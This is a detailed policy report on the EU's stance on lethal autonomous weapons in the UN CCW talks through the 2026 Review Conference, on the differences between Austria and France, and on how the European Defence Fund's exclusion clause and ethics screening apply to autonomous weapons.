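# The EU's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks, and whether its European Defence Fund is consistent with it

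## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what does the EU say in them?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The European Union (EU) takes part as an observer, while its 27 member states are parties to the treaty and also speak for themselves. The EU pays for joint military research and development through the European Defence Fund (EDF), a 2021–2027 budget programme whose founding law bars funding for one kind of autonomous weapon. The European Commission runs the Fund under the EU's powers over industry and research, whereas the EU's position in Geneva is foreign policy, which the member states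 settle among themselves.

### The treaty, the expert group and the rule of consensus

The CCW has 128 states parties. The convention itself is a general framework, and its five protocols contain the prohibitions. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, Protocol IV prohibits blinding lasers, and others cover mines and booby traps or explosives left behind by war. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this forum would most naturally be a sixth protocol. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of 21 November.

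A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does most of the work on LAWS. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, and every party may send one. In 2023 the parties gave the Group the mandate it worked under for the next three years. It had to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with other possible measures, as restated in the report of the 2025 annual meeting (United Nations, 2025).

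Both "elements" and "instrument" were compromise terms. "Elements" are draft content, such as a definition, a list of prohibitions or a duty to test weapons before use. An "instrument" could be a legally binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on its content, while those that did not could take part without conceding that a treaty would follow. A mandate to negotiate an instrument would have gone further. At the opening of the final session on 31 August 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegations that he expected only the set of elements from them, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had been revising a "rolling text" after each round of talks, and the Group finished its work on that text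 during the night of 4 September, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported.

The mandate also required the Group to work and to adopt its report by consensus, which in the CCW means that nobody objects. The parties make all their other decisions the same way, including those on a meeting's agenda and rules of procedure, so one delegation can stop a conference before substantive discussion begins. Many other UN bodies can settle such a dispute by majority vote. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and has become a condition for doing anything.

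### Three disputed terms

States dispute the definition of LAWS because it would determine which weapons any new rules cover. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in The Express Tribune, 2026) describes them as weapons that select targets and use force against them without human intervention, and notes that countries already develop and use them. A broad definition would include air-defence guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have had for decades. A narrow one might cover only machines that nobody could recall after launch, which few armies would admit to wanting.

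Under the proposed two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and regulate all others, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. Governments can support this approach but disagree about which weapons belong in the first tier. A first tier containing only weapons that existing law already forbids would restate that law for a new technology, while one that also included weapons that escape human control, or weapons aimed at people, would create a new prohibition.

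There are two competing standards for the human role. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which is also the standard in the EDF Regulation. It has no agreed definition, but people who use it generally mean that, at a minimum, someone must understand the weapon and the situation well enough, and be able to intervene in time, for the attack to count as that person's decision. The EU's diplomats instead use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", under which the amount of supervision varies with the target and the surroundings. A ship's crew under missile attack on the open sea could leave more to the machine than someone operating a drone over a town. "Judgment" is the American term, which the US Defense Department has used in its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding when and where to use the weapon, while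 control suggests some influence over it afterwards. The EU's phrase sets no minimum below which a weapon becomes unacceptable, though the two standards need not conflict, since one could argue that control is meaningful only when it fits the context.

### What an observer with 27 members can say

Løvold notes that the EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995. It can speak and circulate papers, but it has no part in the consensus, unlike its member states, which also make national statements. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, for example, the Dutch ambassador opened by saying that he was speaking in his national capacity, in addition to the EU's statement.

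EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity, so the common position includes only what all 27 governments can accept. Because the members differ on how far and how fast to go on LAWS, the common position is a poor guide to what a particular government wants.

Three texts set out that line. The European Union's *CCW Conference 2024* (2024) is a statement to the annual meeting of the parties in Geneva in mid-November 2024. Its *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee* (2025) was made in New York on 23 October 2025 to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament. A month later, the European Union (2025), jointly with Norway, Ukraine and six other countries, submitted a working paper to the parties to the CCW (CCW/MSP/2025/WP.1). The paper was for the general exchange of views at that year's annual meeting, but that exchange did not take place. Reaching Critical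 Will, a disarmament monitoring project, recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and went straight to its final report.

| | November 2024 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "appropriate levels of human control" | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | same as October |
| Two-tier approach | EU "supports" it | "offers a path" to "possible prohibition and regulation" | EU "recalls its support" |
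| Ethics, in the passage on LAWS | absent | present | present |
| Target date | preferably before the end of 2025 | end of 2026 | end of 2026 |
| Form of the instrument | no preference | no preference | no preference |

The EU consistently says that human beings must remain accountable for decisions over the use of force, that IHL applies to these weapons, and that the CCW is "the relevant international forum" for dealing with them. The choice of forum matters because Russia or the United States can block any outcome in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly can vote. The General Assembly held informal consultations on LAWS in New York in May 2025. In October the EU merely noted them, and in the same passage it named the CCW as the place where it expected results. Both 2025 texts appeal to "major military powers" to engage constructively. The argument for accepting the risk of a blocked outcome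 is that rules without those powers would leave out some of the armies most likely to field the weapons.

The EU's statements changed little between 2024 and 2025. The later ones mention "judgment" as well as "control" and ethical considerations as well as the law, and the target date is a year later. The word "possible" before "prohibition" in the October text is a hedge. The EU did not repeat it in November, when it only recalled its support for the two-tier approach.

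None of the three texts contains a call for a legally binding instrument or the phrase "meaningful human control". The EU asked for "concrete results" by the end of 2026, which either a protocol or a set of guidelines would satisfy. The UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross were more direct. In a video message to the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference in September 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recalled their joint position that the conference offered states the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

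The EU's silence on this point is not opposition, since the Group's mandate left the form open and the EU could fairly claim to be respecting it. Still, its October speech also covered several other weapons treaties, which allows a useful comparison. The EU called on every state to ratify or accede to the Arms Trade Treaty, to which all its members belong. It affirmed only the "humanitarian objectives" of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which several members have not joined, and asked nobody to sign. So the EU does call for binding law when its members agree on it, and uses weaker language when they do not. Its wording on LAWS fits the second pattern.

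### The Council conclusions of 2026

In 2026 the member states tried to agree on a fuller common position for the Review Conference, in the form of Council conclusions. These are texts that the governments adopt together in the Council of the EU to guide the Union's diplomats. An early-2026 agenda for one of the Council's working parties included an item on possible elements for the conclusions (Council of the EU, 2026).

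The drafts are marked LIMITE, so they are not generally published, but their titles and dates are public because the Austrian parliament keeps an online file on the Council of the EU's *Initial draft Council Conclusions on the Seventh Review Conference* (2026). The first draft dates from 12 May. The Council's subgroup on non-proliferation and disarmament had the draft conclusions on its agenda on 20 May, 10 June and 16 September. Twelve governments sent written comments, and seven revised drafts followed the first. France commented once, in early June, and Austria commented in June and September. The work paused over the summer and resumed on 10 September, six days after the GGE had adopted its report, so the members were probably adjusting the text to what the Group had agreed.

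On 22 September six governments (Austria, Czechia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) commented again. Another draft, dated the same day, went out under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a delegation objects before a deadline. It is the last version in the file, which contains no record of adoption. The members were still amending their joint position less than eight weeks before the Review Conference. The file does not show whether they were arguing about autonomous weapons or about another subject the CCW covers, such as mines.

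### Russia's objection to observers

One of the ten paragraphs in the EU's working paper of November 2025 is about autonomous weapons. Others cover improvised explosive devices, mines and Gaza, and the paper calls Russia's war against Ukraine "an affront to everything we work for here". The EU's 2024 statement used the same words immediately after the opening courtesies to the chair. The EU has used its speaking time to condemn the war since 2022, and the Russian delegation has objected for years.

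Russia's legal argument is that chapter 10 of the CCW's rules of procedure, which covers regional organisations and non-governmental groups, gives them no automatic right to speak in plenary. Its delegate made this argument at the Preparatory Committee in September 2026. He agreed to confirm the rules on condition that observers keep to subjects in which they have expertise and accuse no state party of anything. If they broke that condition, Russia would treat the confirmation as void. Russia had set the same condition at the GGE a week earlier. Both chairs replied in almost identical terms that they took note and would use their powers under the rules while upholding the rights of delegations, which was enough for both meetings to go ahead.

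On 12 and 13 November, the parties to two of the existing protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, held their annual meetings. Russia now wanted observers confined to a single slot at the end of the day, and an assurance that the slot would end if any state party complained that an observer had become political. Løvold reports that the Russian delegate named the EU as the offender and accused it of abusing its observer status. The conditions would have applied equally to campaign groups and other observers not involved in the dispute.

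Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, answered that Russia was asking for an advance veto over what observers say. Germany and other members objected that one delegation would be taking over powers that belong to the president of the conference. The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions, and the British delegate thought a slot at the end of the day implied that observers had nothing to contribute. The United States' support was limited to procedure, since it opposed the binding rules that most EU members wanted. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

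The Review Conference opened the following Monday, and Russia blocked its agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The day before, Løvold had warned that the conference could in theory run its full five days without discussing anything substantive. But during the week a clear majority of states backed a proposal for treaty negotiations, and states moved from arguing about who may speak to arguing about what the Group should do next.

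The dispute disrupted the opening of a five-day conference and had already prevented two protocol meetings from covering any of their agenda, but it is harder to blame for the result. States agreed to draft an instrument over the next two years, which The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) judged well short of the binding ban that many had sought. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which follows the text through its last night, attributes its weakness to Russian and American objections to the wording, above all Russia's refusal of the word "negotiate". The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and more speaking time for the EU would not have changed that, though an extra day might have helped the majority hold out for more.

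## Where do EU member states disagree, and how far apart are Austria and France?

Austria has asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2018. France first favoured a non-binding declaration and now accepts that states should negotiate an instrument, though it does not insist on a binding one. Most other members that speak often in Geneva fall between the two. A group of mostly eastern governments is more reluctant than France and has not joined calls for negotiations that both France and Austria signed.

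### From a declaration and a treaty to two tiers

When the GGE first met in November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration affirming that humans must keep making the ultimate decisions about lethal force. A code of conduct could follow. A declaration creates no legal duties, but governments can agree on one fairly quickly, and some that would never ratify a treaty might sign it. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the Group negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). Neither proposal won consensus, and in 2019 the parties settled for eleven guiding principles.

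Austria then turned to the General Assembly, where it led the first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and it passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna attended by delegations from more than 140 states. Another Austrian-led resolution that year set up the New York consultations of May 2025. These steps let the sixty-odd UN members outside the CCW take part and put pressure on those inside it, but they did not replace the Geneva talks. The Assembly committee's 2025 resolution, as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), calls on the CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

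France shifted its position through the two-tier approach, a version of which it set out in 2022 with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. In 2024, France submitted a joint working paper to the GGE with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway, while Austria submitted its own, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

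France would prohibit fully autonomous weapons, which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would regulate partially autonomous weapons, which may find and attack targets unaided, but only within a task and limits that a commander has set.

The French ban would cover only weapons that act with no commander directing them. Suppose an officer sends a drone over a ten-kilometre stretch of front for an hour to attack anything it recognises as an armoured vehicle. Nobody approves the individual strike, but the officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, and is responsible for the launch. France would therefore count the drone as partially autonomous and regulate it rather than ban it. Armies have little reason to want a weapon that no commander directs, because they could not fit it into a plan, so France would give up very little by renouncing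 such weapons.

Under Austria's 2018 test, the drone's status is less certain because it depends on whether the officer's control counts as meaningful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit the drone outright if it targeted people rather than vehicles, or if its user could not predict its behaviour.

The French version can reasonably be defended because a narrow ban has a better chance of consensus, and the second tier could still usefully limit where, for how long and against what a weapon operates. But each army would decide for itself which limits are appropriate, so a government accused of breaking the rules would have more room to argue than under a ban on a whole category of weapons.

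### Who has called for negotiations

On 5 September 2025 Brazil read a statement to the GGE on behalf of 42 states. They considered the chair's rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were ready to begin them (Brazil, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). Fourteen were EU members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.

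The other thirteen did not join: Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The Dutch government could hardly sign a statement urging others to accept the text, because its own ambassador chaired the Group and had written it.

Austria and France could both sign because the 42 states asked for "an instrument" without specifying its legal form. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British campaign group Article 36 criticised the United Kingdom for staying out and called joining "a very low level of ask". It also noted that the draft contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and thought one was unlikely to be added soon.

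Support has since grown slowly within the EU and faster outside it. Hungary had joined by November 2025, when the group resubmitted its statement as Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025). Greece had joined by 31 August 2026, when Brazil read out an updated version, according to the United Nations transcript. That brought the number of EU supporters to at least 16. Brazil read out 41 names, but Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a final total of 47, so another EU member may have signed late. Including statements by the African Group and individual states, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its parties.

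None of the three versions listed Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Czechia or Croatia. Poland had already taken a different position in 2023, when it sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons with the United States, the United Kingdom and several American allies in Asia and the Pacific. The articles' prohibitions followed from existing international humanitarian law and would have added little to it.

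Fear of Russia probably explains part of this reluctance. Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines around the start of 2026, citing the Russian threat. But Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, also left the treaty and still signed all three versions of Brazil's statement. Hungary and Bulgaria signed too, so the eastern member states don't share a single position.

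### The report of September 2026

The elements that the GGE adopted in September include its first agreed characterisation of LAWS. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The United Nations transcript shows that on 4 September the chair recorded the Group's understanding that the final wording applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. Delegations had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose but had not adopted them.

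The characterisation excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have chosen the timing and either a specific target or a specific group of targets. A formation they have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects from which the machine chooses does not, so the drone sent after any armoured vehicle it finds would be a LAWS. France supported the characterisation on 31 August because it settled only which systems an instrument would cover and left open what to prohibit.

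The Group also agreed on several precautions. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists them:

- a responsible human chain of command and control;
- suitable limits on target types, duration, area and the scale of an operation;
- the ability to stop or disable a weapon where feasible;
- safeguards against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

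Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The Group reached this agreement by cutting text. The draft the chair circulated on 3 September omitted the former paragraph 34, which according to Austria had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible later negotiations. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis, and Brazil thought that weakening it any further would be untenable. Armenia was pleased that the safeguards on reliability had been kept.

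They were removed the next day. Four days after the adoption, delegations at the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference discussed what had been lost, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Ireland regretted the loss of the references to predictability, reliability and traceability, the role of ethical perspectives, and the legal review of weapons after modification. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil objected that the text did not even acknowledge the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right, the first tier in the adopted text is narrower than the law already in force.

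Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The American delegate said the cuts were made because the Group had run out of time on some topics, including the review of modified systems. The cuts also affect the count of 76 supporters, since those governments had endorsed versions from before the final week. Most of those that spoke at the Preparatory Committee still considered the shorter text good enough to negotiate from.

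### Two verdicts and a paper of options

At the Preparatory Committee, Austria's delegate said that the level of ambition had remained "quite below our expectations". He argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", because the Group had already spent ten years deliberating. Austria wanted the Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate and the Group to then complete a protocol.

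France was more satisfied. Its delegate thought the report had a clear structure for a future instrument and confirmed the division between prohibition and regulation. He said the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but acknowledged that views differed and offered to work on any mandate "that could enjoy consensus". Russia had told the same meeting that the GGE should remain a forum for discussions, so France was in effect saying that it would accept less than negotiations. By announcing this flexibility two months early, France gave opponents of negotiations little reason to move, though its position was arguably realistic, since Austria too had to join a consensus in November or leave with nothing.

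Ireland agreed with Austria. Its delegate ruled out renewing the old mandate and asked for negotiations on a new protocol. Italy had begun the process "with a higher level of ambition" but valued the result, and spoke of refining the characterisation when states negotiate an instrument. Spain was glad that the report followed the two-tier approach, which had been a priority for it from the beginning, and wanted "the best possible mandate". Germany would have liked more elements but called the outcome excellent in the circumstances. Italy, Spain and Germany did not ask for a binding instrument on that occasion, although all three had signed Brazil's call for negotiations a week earlier. Portugal had been the most relaxed during the final week, when its delegate reminded the room that nobody was negotiating a treaty and happily supported the text.

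Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had meanwhile circulated a working paper on the options for further work within the CCW. One option was to continue the existing mandate, which Brazil called unacceptable. New Zealand and Ireland welcomed the paper as a basis for discussion but repeated that they wanted negotiations. Singapore said that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

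Panama pointed to another option in the paper, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that had endorsed negotiations would be enough. States would presumably still expect such a conference to work by consensus, so this route might start negotiations without making them easier to finish.

### The mandate of November 2026

The members' differences became concrete when states proposed mandates for the Review Conference. The United States proposed on 4 November that the Group spend five years on a non-binding document. On 13 November Austria, Belgium and Ireland, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, asked for a protocol within a year. Belgium, which had earlier set out options with France, had now joined Austria in calling for a treaty. France and Germany did not sign the 13 November proposal. The table is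 based on a comparison by 日本時事新聞, which drew on the working papers and the adopted final document.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four others | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
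| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument, nature not prejudged | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 days a year |

The parties endorsed the set of elements and instructed the Group to produce an instrument by consensus, leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out. The Group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. He explained that some countries had objected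 to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements. It still falls short of what at least 16 EU members had asked for in August, and well short of the proposal by Austria, Belgium and Ireland. It comes close to France's fallback position of September. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

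On 29 October, three weeks before the decision, the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. It passed with 163 states in favour, nine abstaining and five against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States). No EU member opposed it, and because China was among the nine abstaining, at most eight EU members abstained. Several EU governments that had never signed Brazil's statement must therefore have supported the resolution or stayed away from the vote. A vote in New York commits them to less, since the resolution is not binding and the CCW parties can ignore it.

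### What still separates Austria from France

Austria sees a legally binding protocol as the purpose of the talks, while France sees it as one acceptable result. The new mandate postpones the question to 2028, when the Group must make its recommendation by consensus. As long as the United States and Russia object to a protocol, France will not have to decide whether to support one.

The disagreement over the forum is for now mostly about what to do if the Geneva talks fail. Austria still asks for a protocol to the CCW, and in March 2026 it spoke more often in the GGE than any country except Russia, by Automated Decision Research's count. But it has also built up support in the General Assembly, and it helped lead the efforts to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states negotiated outside the CCW after the CCW had produced too little. France has put its proposals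 on autonomous weapons to the GGE. It eventually joined both of those earlier treaties, unlike Russia, China and the United States, which joined neither, so its preference for the CCW need not be final.

Scope is the hardest of these differences to resolve, because it would remain even if both governments wanted a protocol. In September the French delegate said the report contained "clear prohibitions" and listed what experts still had to work out: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, testing, and accountability in practice. These are all matters of regulation. Austria regretted the loss of paragraph 34 and wanted a protocol that distinguishes acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A binding protocol with France's first tier would still permit the drone that hunts armoured vehicles, within limits on area and time set largely by its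 user.

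## What may the European Defence Fund pay for, and what has it paid for?

The European Defence Fund may pay for research into almost any weapon and for developing it up to certification, but not for producing it. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) excludes from funding any products that international law prohibits, as well as lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can meaningfully control when they strike humans.

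### Budget and decisions

The Regulation, as amended up to December 2025, sets the Fund's budget for 2021–2027 at €9.453 billion, with a third for research and two thirds for development. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), which sets out a newer and much smaller programme, gives the Fund's budget as €7.3 billion without explaining the difference.

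Companies and institutes normally apply as a consortium from at least three countries, which may be EU members, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or, under an amendment of December 2025, Ukraine. The Fund can cover all the costs of research and design, but normally no more than 20% for a prototype and 80% for testing and certification. From the prototype stage onwards, at least two countries must intend to buy the product or use the technology. The EU does not own what development projects produce, and each government still sets its own policy on arms exports.

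The Commission draws up a work programme every year and awards the grants. It needs the backing of a committee of member-state representatives for both, and if the committee delivers no opinion on a decision, the Commission may not adopt it. The governments that speak in Geneva therefore also approve what the Fund pays for. The Commission must also invite the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to assist the committee. One of the three main fields for the work programmes is "engagement and effectors", military terms for weapons and the systems that direct them.

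### The exclusion clause, phrase by phrase

The clause denies support to projects that develop "lethal autonomous weapons" "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over their "selection and engagement decisions" in "strikes against humans". A project is ineligible only if the weapon meets all of these conditions. The Regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control", so applicants and officials have little more than the wording to go by.

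The autonomy clause covers only "lethal" weapons, so reconnaissance drones, supply robots, jammers and mine-clearing vehicles fall outside it, however autonomous they are. It also mentions only weapons, whereas the bar on internationally prohibited items covers "products and technologies". The Fund could therefore arguably pay for software that recognises targets, provided the project does not develop the weapon that will use it. That argument gets weaker the more closely a project ties the software to a particular weapon.

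The clause seems to cover research too, although a literal reader might conclude otherwise because the Regulation distinguishes "research actions" from "development actions". The bar on internationally prohibited products also refers to actions "for the development of" those products, and lawmakers can hardly have meant to let the Fund pay for research into chemical weapons.

The phrase "without the possibility for" makes the clause a test of a weapon's design. A weapon with one mode in which an operator approves each attack and another in which it attacks unaided would probably pass, because the first mode makes control possible, even if an army later used only the second. This wording is practical because nobody has used the weapon yet when the Commission decides on a grant, so officials can only judge the planned design.

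Not every form of intervention satisfies the clause, because it refers to "meaningful human control". An abort button that works only in the last half second before impact lets the operator intervene, but hardly gives them meaningful control. The clause does not specify how much time and information would be enough.

The control must extend to "selection and engagement decisions", that is, choosing a target and attacking it. It need not extend to navigation, searching or formation flying. The "and" is ambiguous for a weapon that picks its own targets and lets an operator only veto the attack. The weapon is ineligible if the clause requires control over both decisions, but the clause does not exclude it if it covers only weapons that allow control over neither. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the clause better, although an operator who sees the chosen target and has time to reject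 it arguably controls the selection as well.

The clause covers only "strikes against humans", so it allows fully autonomous weapons aimed at missiles, drones, radars or empty vehicles. Unlike the ban the ICRC wants, it also allows autonomous weapons aimed at people, so long as meaningful control remains possible.

The clause ends with an exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Early warning systems are not weapons, and most countermeasures hit missiles or drones, so the clause would not have excluded them anyway. The exception matters only for countermeasures that might strike people, such as an air-defence system firing at a crewed aircraft. On the broadest reading, it could cover an automatic gun guarding a base against intruders. It is at least as natural to read it more narrowly, as protecting work on defences against other countries' autonomous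 weapons.

### The separate bar on prohibited products

The other half of Article 10(6) excludes products and technologies whose use, development or production "is prohibited by applicable international law". This clearly covers chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Its application to autonomous weapons is less clear because no treaty prohibits them as a category. A particular weapon might still be unlawful because its users could not direct it at a specific military target, and the Fund could not then pay for it, whatever the degree of human control.

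In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) argues that lawmakers would not have added a second rule if they had thought existing law was enough. That is plausible, though legislators sometimes add a rule only to reassure voters or each other.

The Geneva talks also affect the two rules differently. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021) reproduces a recital, one of the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, under which the eligibility of new products should be "subject to developments in international law". If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, the weapons it banned could become ineligible without an amendment to the Regulation. Non-binding guidelines would not have that effect. But the Fund's funding period ends in 2027, a year before the GGE is due to recommend a legal form, so the talks will affect eligibility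 in this way only if a successor to the Fund keeps the rule.

### How Parliament obtained the clause

The Commission's 2018 proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital. As Turek quotes it, the recital stated that products' eligibility should follow international law, and gave as an example weapons "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" over engagement. Without a treaty on such weapons, the recital would have excluded nothing by itself.

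In a non-binding resolution of 12 September 2018, the European Parliament called for an international ban on autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control, and for negotiations to begin. The Fund needed Parliament's approval as co-legislator, so members of Parliament could try to write part of this demand into law. Their first amendment would have barred the Fund from financing weapons without meaningful human control over the functions of "selecting and attacking individual targets".

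The final text is narrower. It requires only that control be possible, covers only strikes against humans, and exempts defensive countermeasures. It also drops the word "individual", which makes it easier to argue that an operator who approves a group of targets has enough control. Turek does not record who asked for each change, but the resistance probably came from the governments in the Council, with which Parliament was negotiating, because some of them opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. Parliament kept its preferred standard, in a binding rule rather than a recital, but the rule covers fewer weapons.

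All 27 governments voted for the Regulation. They were voting on the whole Fund, so this is weak evidence that each of them supported the clause, but it shows that they were willing to accept it.

### Three weapons under the clause

The following are readings of the text, not rulings by the Commission or a court.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. One that attacks people is probably eligible for the Fund's money if an operator can see the target it has chosen and abort the attack in time. Eligibility could also depend on whether the munition breaks off its attack when the radio link fails, because the operator cannot control one that carries on. The Commission could reasonably ask an applicant how the weapon behaves when jammed, because jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine.

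An interceptor that shoots down drones by itself is the easiest case. It is eligible because it does not strike humans, and it would also be eligible as a defensive countermeasure. If its designers also meant it to attack crewed helicopters, it would have to rely on the exception for defensive countermeasures or allow meaningful human control over those attacks.

It is much harder to say how the clause applies to a swarm of drones that picks out vehicles with people inside. On one reading, the targets are vehicles, so the swarm does not carry out strikes against humans and needs no human control. This matches the usual distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle weapons. On the other reading, destroying a vehicle with its crew inside is a strike against humans, since the designers know that the crew will probably die. The wording allows both readings, but the second seems better for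 a clause about lethal weapons, because the first would let the Fund support a machine that kills people without supervision as long as they are in a vehicle.

If the second reading is right, the swarm is still eligible for funding when an operator can meaningfully control its attacks. One person watching forty drones that strike within seconds of each other might have an abort button for each drone and still be unable to judge the targets.

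### The ethics screening

Ethics screening is a separate requirement under Article 7 of the Regulation, in addition to the eligibility rules. It applies to every proposal and has up to four steps:

1. The consortium assesses itself. It fills in a form covering subjects such as personal data, research on people, the environment and artificial intelligence. If the project involves AI, a Commission guide sets out principles including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Applicants have to identify the weapon's automated or autonomous functions and consider whether AI could make it indiscriminate.
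2. The Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, looking for "serious ethical issues".
3. Proposals that raise such issues may go to a fuller ethics assessment, again by the Commission and experts.
4. The Commission rejects a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. For sensitive work that it allows, it writes conditions into the funding agreement, which the consortium must accept before receiving a grant.

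Turek notes that the guide uses slightly modified language from the exclusion clause. Where AI supports or influences human decisions, applicants must explain how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. This requirement is broader than the clause because it is not limited to lethal weapons or to strikes against humans. The guide also expects applicants to consider risks during and after deployment, although the Fund's involvement ends with development.

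Before sensitive activities start, participants must also obtain any approvals that national or local ethics committees require. They keep these documents and give them to the Commission on request.

The Commission recruits the experts through calls addressed to defence ministries, research institutes, universities, business associations and defence companies. The experts must have varied backgrounds, particularly in defence ethics, and may not work on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. Their home governments validate their security credentials.

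Outsiders can learn about the procedure but not much about individual decisions. The Regulation requires the ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible" and to be reviewed in the Fund's interim evaluation, which covers the period to July 2024. It also keeps the list of experts secret. It does not oblige the Commission to publish a consortium's self-assessment, the experts' findings or the conditions in a grant agreement. Turek recommended inviting the Fund's officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control.

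### Projects involving autonomy

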